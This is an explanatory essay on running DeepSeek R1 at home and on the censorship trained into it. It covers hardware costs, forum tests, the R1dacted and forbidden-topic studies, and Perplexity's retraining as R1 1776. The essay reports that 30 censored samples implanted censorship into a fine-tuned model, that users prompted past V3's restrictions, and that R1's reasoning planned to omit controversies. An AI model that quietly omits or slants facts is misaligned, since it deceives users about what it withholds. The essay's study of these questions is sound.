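Running the model from an SSD needed the least equipment. AI News' *Mistral Small 3 24B and Tulu 3 405B* (2025) recorded a thread (165, 57) whose author ran R1 at 2.13 tokens per second on a gaming PC with 96 GB of RAM and no GPU. The computer kept as much of the model as it could in RAM and read the rest from a fast SSD as needed. Even Unsloth's smallest version requires reading around 7 GB per token, so the drive's speed limits how fast the model generates text. One commenter proposed combining several drives for about $1,000 to reach 60 GB per second, which would raise the limit to about 8 tokens per second for that version.

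In March 2025 Apple's new Mac Studio offered 512 GB of memory in a single quiet machine. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324*, Willison reported that Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's MLX library, had the updated V3 running on it at over 20 tokens per second within hours of the model's release. Because the model was stored at 4 bits, the Mac had to read only about half as much data per token as Carrigan's machine.

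| Set-up | Memory | Bits | Cost | Tokens per second | Time for 7,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM plus four RTX 3090s | 384 GB + 96 GB | 1, by the recap | not given | not given | – |
| Eight Mac Minis | 512 GB | not given | about $20,000 | not given | – |
| Two new EPYCs (Carrigan) | 768 GB | 8 | $6,000 | 6–8 | 15–19 min |
| One used EPYC | 512 GB | 4 | $2,000 | 3.5–4.25 | 27–33 min |
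| Two H100s, Unsloth version | 160 GB | 1.58 | over $30,000 | 14 | 8 min |
| Gaming PC with SSD | 96 GB + SSD | not given | not given | 2.13 | 55 min |
| Mac Studio, V3-0324 | 512 GB | 4 | $9,499 | over 20 | under 6 min |

The H100 cost is based on the 2026 guide's figure of more than $15,000 for an 80 GB card. The Mac's time is slightly misleading because V3-0324 is not a reasoning model and its answers are usually much shorter.

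### Whether it was worth doing

The critics were right about cost. In the December thread comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI News recorded a claim that DeepSeek's API was about five times cheaper than the electricity for some local builds. The arithmetic supports this. According to Miron, Carrigan's machine uses just under 400 watts. At 7 tokens per second, it would need 40 hours and up to 16 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens, or about $2.40 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. DeepSeek's API charged $0.28 for the same output from V3, at a promotional price, and $2.19 from R1. An owner running R1 would therefore roughly break even on electricity and never recover the $6,000 spent on the machine. Even with free electricity, it would have to generate R1 tokens continuously for about 12 years before the API output charges saved equaled its purchase price.

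DeepSeek's advantage comes largely from serving many users at once, while a home machine usually has only one. A server can read a parameter once and use it for many customers' tokens, so two H100s can generate ten times as many tokens in total as they do for one person. Commenters in a smaller V3 thread (86, 46) made much the same argument for running the model on a server with many users.

Critics also thought the speeds were too low for real work. In the SSD thread, some put the minimum at 5 tokens per second, and others said that a context of 2,000 tokens was too short for coding. In a later Hacker News exchange, selfhoster11 noted that people could stream R1 from an SSD at about 1 token per second. Someone replied that such demonstrations set local AI back, because newcomers who tried them would have "an awful experience". This complaint is fair for the most extreme setups but applies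 less to the EPYC builds. In favor of those builds, selfhoster11 pointed out that once a model no longer fits on a GPU, R1 can be more comfortable to run than Llama 3 70B, since it uses about half as many parameters per token.

The main argument for local use was privacy. In AI News, some commenters suggested running V3 locally to keep data off DeepSeek's servers. Because the weights were open, users could also pay a different company to run the model. In late December, one member offered to pay extra for a trusted host that deleted prompts (63, 59). Commenters in AI News blamed the shortage of hosts on the model's size and on DeepSeek's promotional prices, which others could not match without losing money. By the end of January, OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure both offered R1. After that, distrust of DeepSeek's servers was no longer much of a reason to buy a $6,000 machine, though distrust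 of every provider still was.

Members also wanted to be independent of outside services. At the end of January, DeepSeek's API was timing out so often that someone started a thread mocking it with a gravestone (246, 83). In a much larger thread about a possible US ban (1,371, 863), according to AI News, commenters pointed out that a ban would be hard to enforce against a model people could download and run offline. One user in *How to run DeepSeek R1 locally* had downloaded all of R1 in case it disappeared, and hoped that in ten years GPU memory would be cheap enough to run it.

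Some people enjoyed building their own machines and weren't mainly concerned with the price per token. Setting up the $2,000 server involves a long list of BIOS changes and a row of small fans zip-tied over the memory, and Digital Spaceport promised "a lot of fun" to anyone who likes tinkering. *Miqumaxx box* calls the whole guide "probably huge cope" compared with building a GPU machine, but mentions other uses for the processors and memory.

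### Large models at home in late 2026

Home hardware has improved since then, but the largest open models have grown faster than the memory in most home computers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs about 800 GB at 4 bits, half the precision Carrigan used for R1, so it would not fit in his 768 GB machine. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes how to split Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 across four Framework Desktop computers to get around the memory limit. AMD makes the chips, so the guide is partly an advertisement, but it shows that a manufacturer now documents clusters like the proposed stack of Mac Minis.

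Memory prices have risen steeply since Carrigan published his list. RAM was already more than half of his budget, and even a doubling in its price would add $3,400 to the machine. The 2026 guide still lists a similar build at about $6,000, which now looks too low. Upgrading the memory later is also expensive, because it usually means replacing all 24 modules.

Smaller mixtures of experts suit home use better. *Running Large DeepSeek Models Locally with RTX 5090 and AMD Epyc* describes a DeepSeek model of about 151 GB running at roughly 24 tokens per second on a server with 256 GB of DDR4 and a single gaming card, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The model is probably V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, about a third of R1's active count. By November 2026, Willison was writing about running a still smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. A model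 that size needs about 14 GB at 4 bits.

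## The dispute over censorship of Tiananmen and other topics

Running R1 at home keeps prompts off DeepSeek's servers, but it doesn't remove anything that DeepSeek trained into the model. This matters for political questions because Chinese law requires AI services to enforce the state's censorship. People usually tested DeepSeek by asking about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, in which troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. Fortune (2025) warned on 27 January that anyone seeking information on such topics in the app or on the website would be "sorely disappointed". Members of r/LocalLLaMA tested whether copies on their own machines behaved the same way and got different results, partly because people used "DeepSeek's censorship" to mean a filter on the website, answers trained into the full model, or the behaviour of the distilled models.

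### How to tell a filter from a trained answer

DeepSeek's website and app run a filter alongside the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 paper, examined the data passing between server and user in five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek's. It found that services blocked users' questions, the models' answers, and web searches. When a service blocked an answer or a search, some data still reached the user. This fits what people saw on DeepSeek's website, where an answer could appear and then be replaced by a stock apology. Slides on the research from the Censored Planet Lab show such messages, including "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope."

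Even when downloaded, full R1 skips its reasoning on many questions about Chinese politics and gives a prepared-sounding response, usually the Chinese government's position and occasionally a refusal.

The distilled models' responses to political questions are harder to predict. Each model started with the tendencies of its Qwen or Llama base, and may have picked up some of R1's tendencies from DeepSeek's fine-tuning samples, most of which were generated with R1.

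To distinguish the website's filter from the model's weights, a tester can put the same question to R1 on DeepSeek's website and to R1 on another company's server or a private machine. If the answer disappears only on the website, the filter removed it, but if both copies produce the same official text, the text comes from the weights. For a distilled model, the tester also needs to question the base model. When the distilled Llama 70B refuses something that plain Llama 3.3 answers, the refusal must come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. These comparisons require the tester to record the model's exact name, start a fresh conversation each time and repeat the question.

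### The threads

AI News recorded the following threads in late January 2025. The dates are those of the issues' coverage.

| Thread | Forum | Dates | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "o1 performance at ~1/50th the cost.. and Open Source!!" | r/LocalLLaMA | 17–20 January | 668 | 237 |
| "Notes on Deepseek r1" | r/LocalLLaMA | 23–24 January | 497 | 167 |
| "OpenAI employee's reaction to Deepseek" | r/LocalLLaMA | 24–27 January | 1,239 | 256 |
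| "No censorship when running Deepseek locally." | r/LocalLLaMA | 27–28 January | 105 | 40 |
| "Deepseek censorship is more tolerable than Western censorship" | r/LocalLLaMA | 27–28 January | 128 | 102 |
| "'Every model has censorship' is an ignorant argument" | another subreddit | 24–27 January | 179 | 146 |
| "DeepSeek censorship: 1984 'rectifying' in real time" | another subreddit | 27–28 January | 420 | 148 |
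| "I need to make sure not to deviate from the script..." | another subreddit | 27–28 January | 253 | 80 |

On r/LocalLLaMA, censorship mostly came up in threads about other topics. It was the main subject of only two of the five threads, and both scored below 130, far less than the App Store thread. This suggests that most members wanted to talk about other things, but the evidence is weak because AI News listed only some of the forum's threads.

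The main disagreement was already present on release day, when some users in the "1/50th the cost" thread warned that Chinese companies might build the values of the Chinese Communist Party into their models, according to AI News. Others replied that American companies also add guardrails, which reflect American politics and culture. A few days later, "Notes on Deepseek r1" praised the model's writing as uncensored. One commenter in AI News objected that R1 still triggered censorship frequently. Both could have been right, since a model can write short stories freely and still censor its answers about Taiwan.

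The thread about the OpenAI employee was mainly about data privacy, but some commenters in AI News noted that DeepSeek repeated party narratives. They wanted fully open models for this reason, like the reproduction Hugging Face was working on.

The "more tolerable" thread had almost as many comments as points. The poster thought DeepSeek handled sensitive topics better than American models did, and that any link to the Chinese state didn't matter for their own use. Commenters added examples of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models blocking requests or lecturing them. Others were more worried that R1's visible reasoning sometimes included steps for matching the Chinese government's views. The poster of the "ignorant argument" thread, on the other subreddit, argued that censorship in Chinese and American models is not comparable, because China's protects an authoritarian government from criticism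 and applies to every Chinese model.

### Why tests at home conflicted

The post "No censorship when running Deepseek locally" included a screenshot in which a local copy described the massacre, its casualties and the government's suppression of the subject. Commenters replied that DeepSeek models from Ollama were often distilled ones. One of them had run the full model, quantized to about 6 bits, and got a censored response. Another had used V3 through OpenRouter and found the censorship only on DeepSeek's website. The results probably came from three different models, which would explain why they seem to conflict. The screenshot was good evidence about the poster's copy but weak evidence about full R1.

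On Lemmy, a network of discussion sites similar to Reddit, manicdave reported that a distilled 7B model's response depended on spelling. The model answered a question about "Tiananmen square", refused one about "Tianenmen square", and answered again when manicdave returned to the correct spelling. In a later comment, manicdave reported the same pattern in both Qwen and Llama versions.

manicdave concluded that the local model contained a badly made filter. A downloaded model has no separate keyword filter, however, so the difference must come from how the trained network responds to the two spellings, from the rest of the conversation, or from chance. The conversation may well have played a part, because the successful answer referred back to the previous question. The refusal itself is more informative. It began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and it matches a stock refusal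 from full R1 word for word. Since the Llama versions produced it too, it most likely came from DeepSeek's training samples and not from Qwen.

Two careful people can disagree by chance alone, because models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates and can answer the same prompt differently. If a model refuses a question 30 percent of the time, two people who each ask once have a 42 percent chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting different results. Ten attempts would produce at least one refusal about 97 percent of the time, but most people who posted screenshots had asked once or twice.

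### Systematic tests of the weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran the largest of these tests on full R1. They took their topics from an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and grouped them into 96 categories. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. They counted a response as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning and either gave a stock answer favorable to China or refused to answer. Stock answers made up 97.3 percent of the censored responses, and refusals made up the rest. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 said that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

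To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers wrote a new set of 30 questions per category, because they had selected the original 10,030 questions for being censored. R1 censored every new question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90 percent in 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for Mao's Great Leap Forward. These rates apply to topics that Chinese censors had already singled out.

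The researchers also gave the original questions to other models, and to R1 in translation.

| Model and language | Censored share of the 10,030 questions |
|---|---|
| Full R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| Full R1, Chinese | 99.57% |
| Full R1, Korean | 81.34% |
| Full R1, Farsi | 61.16% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models, English | 0.15–0.30% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba's reasoning model), English | 0.13% |

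V3 and R1 share a base model, so the gap between them suggests that most of R1's behavior came from later training. QwQ refused only 13 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Forum members had noticed the same difference between DeepSeek's weights and its hosted service.

Naseh and colleagues found that a few censored answers in the training data can pass R1's censorship on to another model. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning samples and mixed in some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, about 3 percent of the total, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Since the distilled models had very low censorship rates, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably contained very few censored political answers, which is plausible for a collection made up mostly of mathematics and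 code.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, got a different result for the distilled Llama 70B. It refused topics in every politically sensitive group, including Taiwan, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship. Llama 3.3 answered in all of these groups, so the refusals came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. To find refused topics, the researchers built a crawler that gets a model to list topics it avoids and uses each answer to look for more. The crawler then has the model write six requests about each topic and checks whether it refuses at least half the time. On a model whose safety training data was public, this method recovered 83 percent of the topics the model had learned to refuse.

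These refusals are hard to reconcile with the 0.15 percent refusal rate that Naseh and colleagues measured for the same model. The crawler looks for refusals and can find topics that rarely come up, while Naseh and colleagues averaged over questions taken mainly from social media. But a model that refuses half of all requests about Taiwan should refuse more than about 15 of 10,030 questions about China. The two teams may also have formatted their prompts differently, which could change whether the model reasons before it answers. In a sample of 300 responses from the distilled Llama 70B, Rager and colleagues found that 96 percent of refusals came with empty reasoning. Together, the studies support the mixed reports from home users. Distilled models refuse some political questions, but much less consistently than full R1.

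A response without reasoning was not necessarily censored. Only 60 percent of these responses were refusals. The others included short, harmless answers and longer texts in line with Chinese Communist Party positions.

### Retraining the model

Commenters in the "1984" thread argued that anyone could make an uncensored version of R1 because its weights were open. Within a month the search company Perplexity had made one, which it called R1 1776 after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on a multilingual set of 40,000 prompts about them. In *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes testing the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models scoring the answers for evasion or sanitizing. It reported that the model engaged with the sensitive subjects and kept its ability in mathematics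 and reasoning. The published comparison, shown in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, covers general knowledge, reading comprehension and two mathematics tests.

Outside tests partly support this. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it through Perplexity's API, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate. Users had been prompting their way past V3's restrictions since December 2024, as The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024) reported, and Naseh and colleagues likewise got original R1 to answer nearly all of their questions. They then had two OpenAI models compare these answers with R1 1776's on 600 questions. One judge found original R1 more factually accurate in 58 percent of cases and the other in 62.5 percent. These percentages deserve some caution because the judges were language models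 and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

Rager and colleagues found that the 70B version of R1 1776 answered questions in every group of political topics they checked when run at 16 bits, but refused topics in ten of those groups at 8 bits. When asked about Tiananmen, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and gave R1's familiar refusal. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that Perplexity's API had been serving the quantized version, while the company had evaluated the unquantized one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

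The finding matters more for r/LocalLLaMA than for most people because its members nearly always run quantized models. It covers only one model in one 8-bit format, so it doesn't show that every quantized copy refuses. But someone who downloads a quantized R1 1776 can't assume that Perplexity's results apply to it.

Reactions to R1 1776 on other forums were mixed. Cat's Lemmy post, *Perplexity open sources R1 1776, a version of the DeepSeek R1 model*, reached a score of 196 with 29 comments. One commenter denied that the new answers were critical of China, writing that "Facts can't be critical". On Hugging Face, a user replying to fdaudens's announcement complained that Perplexity was correcting a biased model with a second biased dataset. That objection is a reasonable warning, and the accuracy results give it some support, but it would need examples of slanted answers to show that the new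 dataset is biased.

The claim that open weights make censorship removable is mostly right, but few people can remove it. Retraining a model of R1's size is beyond the means of most hobbyists and, according to Naseh and colleagues, beyond academic budgets. Members depended on a company with enough hardware to retrain the model and publish the result, an option that users of closed models don't have.

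### American guardrails and everyday use

The research is also relevant to the argument about American guardrails. Before building their own collection, Naseh and colleagues tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political topics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83 percent of them, because many asked for something harmful that involved China. Counting R1's refusals alone would therefore exaggerate how unusual it is. Rager and colleagues found that American and Chinese models refuse mostly the same requests about crime and differ mainly on politics.

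That difference is large. R1 censored the 10,030 questions even though three American models had raised no safety objection to them. "Every model has censorship" is true in a general sense, but these restrictions aren't equivalent. However, both studies looked for topics sensitive in China, and neither looked for political subjects that American models avoid and R1 discusses freely, so they can't show that American models are politically neutral. Naseh and colleagues also used o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference when comparing R1 with R1 1776, which assumes the neutrality that some forum members disputed.

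Censorship made little practical difference to many members. Someone debugging a program would hardly ever encounter it, though The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* called the handling of censored topics R1's main limitation. Naseh and colleagues also found no sign of censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate sensitive articles. Members who used the model for code, mathematics or their own documents had good reason to care more about price and speed.

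Users may not notice when censorship affects them. Good results in mathematics don't rule it out. The 7B model that learned to censor questions about Taiwan scored 20 percent on the AIME, compared with 16.7 percent for the version trained without the censored answers. Refusals are easy to spot, but they were rare among the censored responses in *R1dacted*, so software that checks R1's output only for refusals would miss nearly all the censorship.

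R1's crudest official answers, like the one on Taiwan, probably fool few readers who know the subject, but omissions are harder to catch. Willison (2025) quoted a passage of R1's reasoning about Xinjiang, seen by the journalist Jon Keegan, that included a plan to "Avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant." *R1dacted*'s main definition would not count such an answer as censored, because R1 reasoned first. Commenters in the "script" thread, where R1 reasoned in a similar way about Taiwan, admired how openly it displayed this reasoning, which an application that shows only the final answer would hide.
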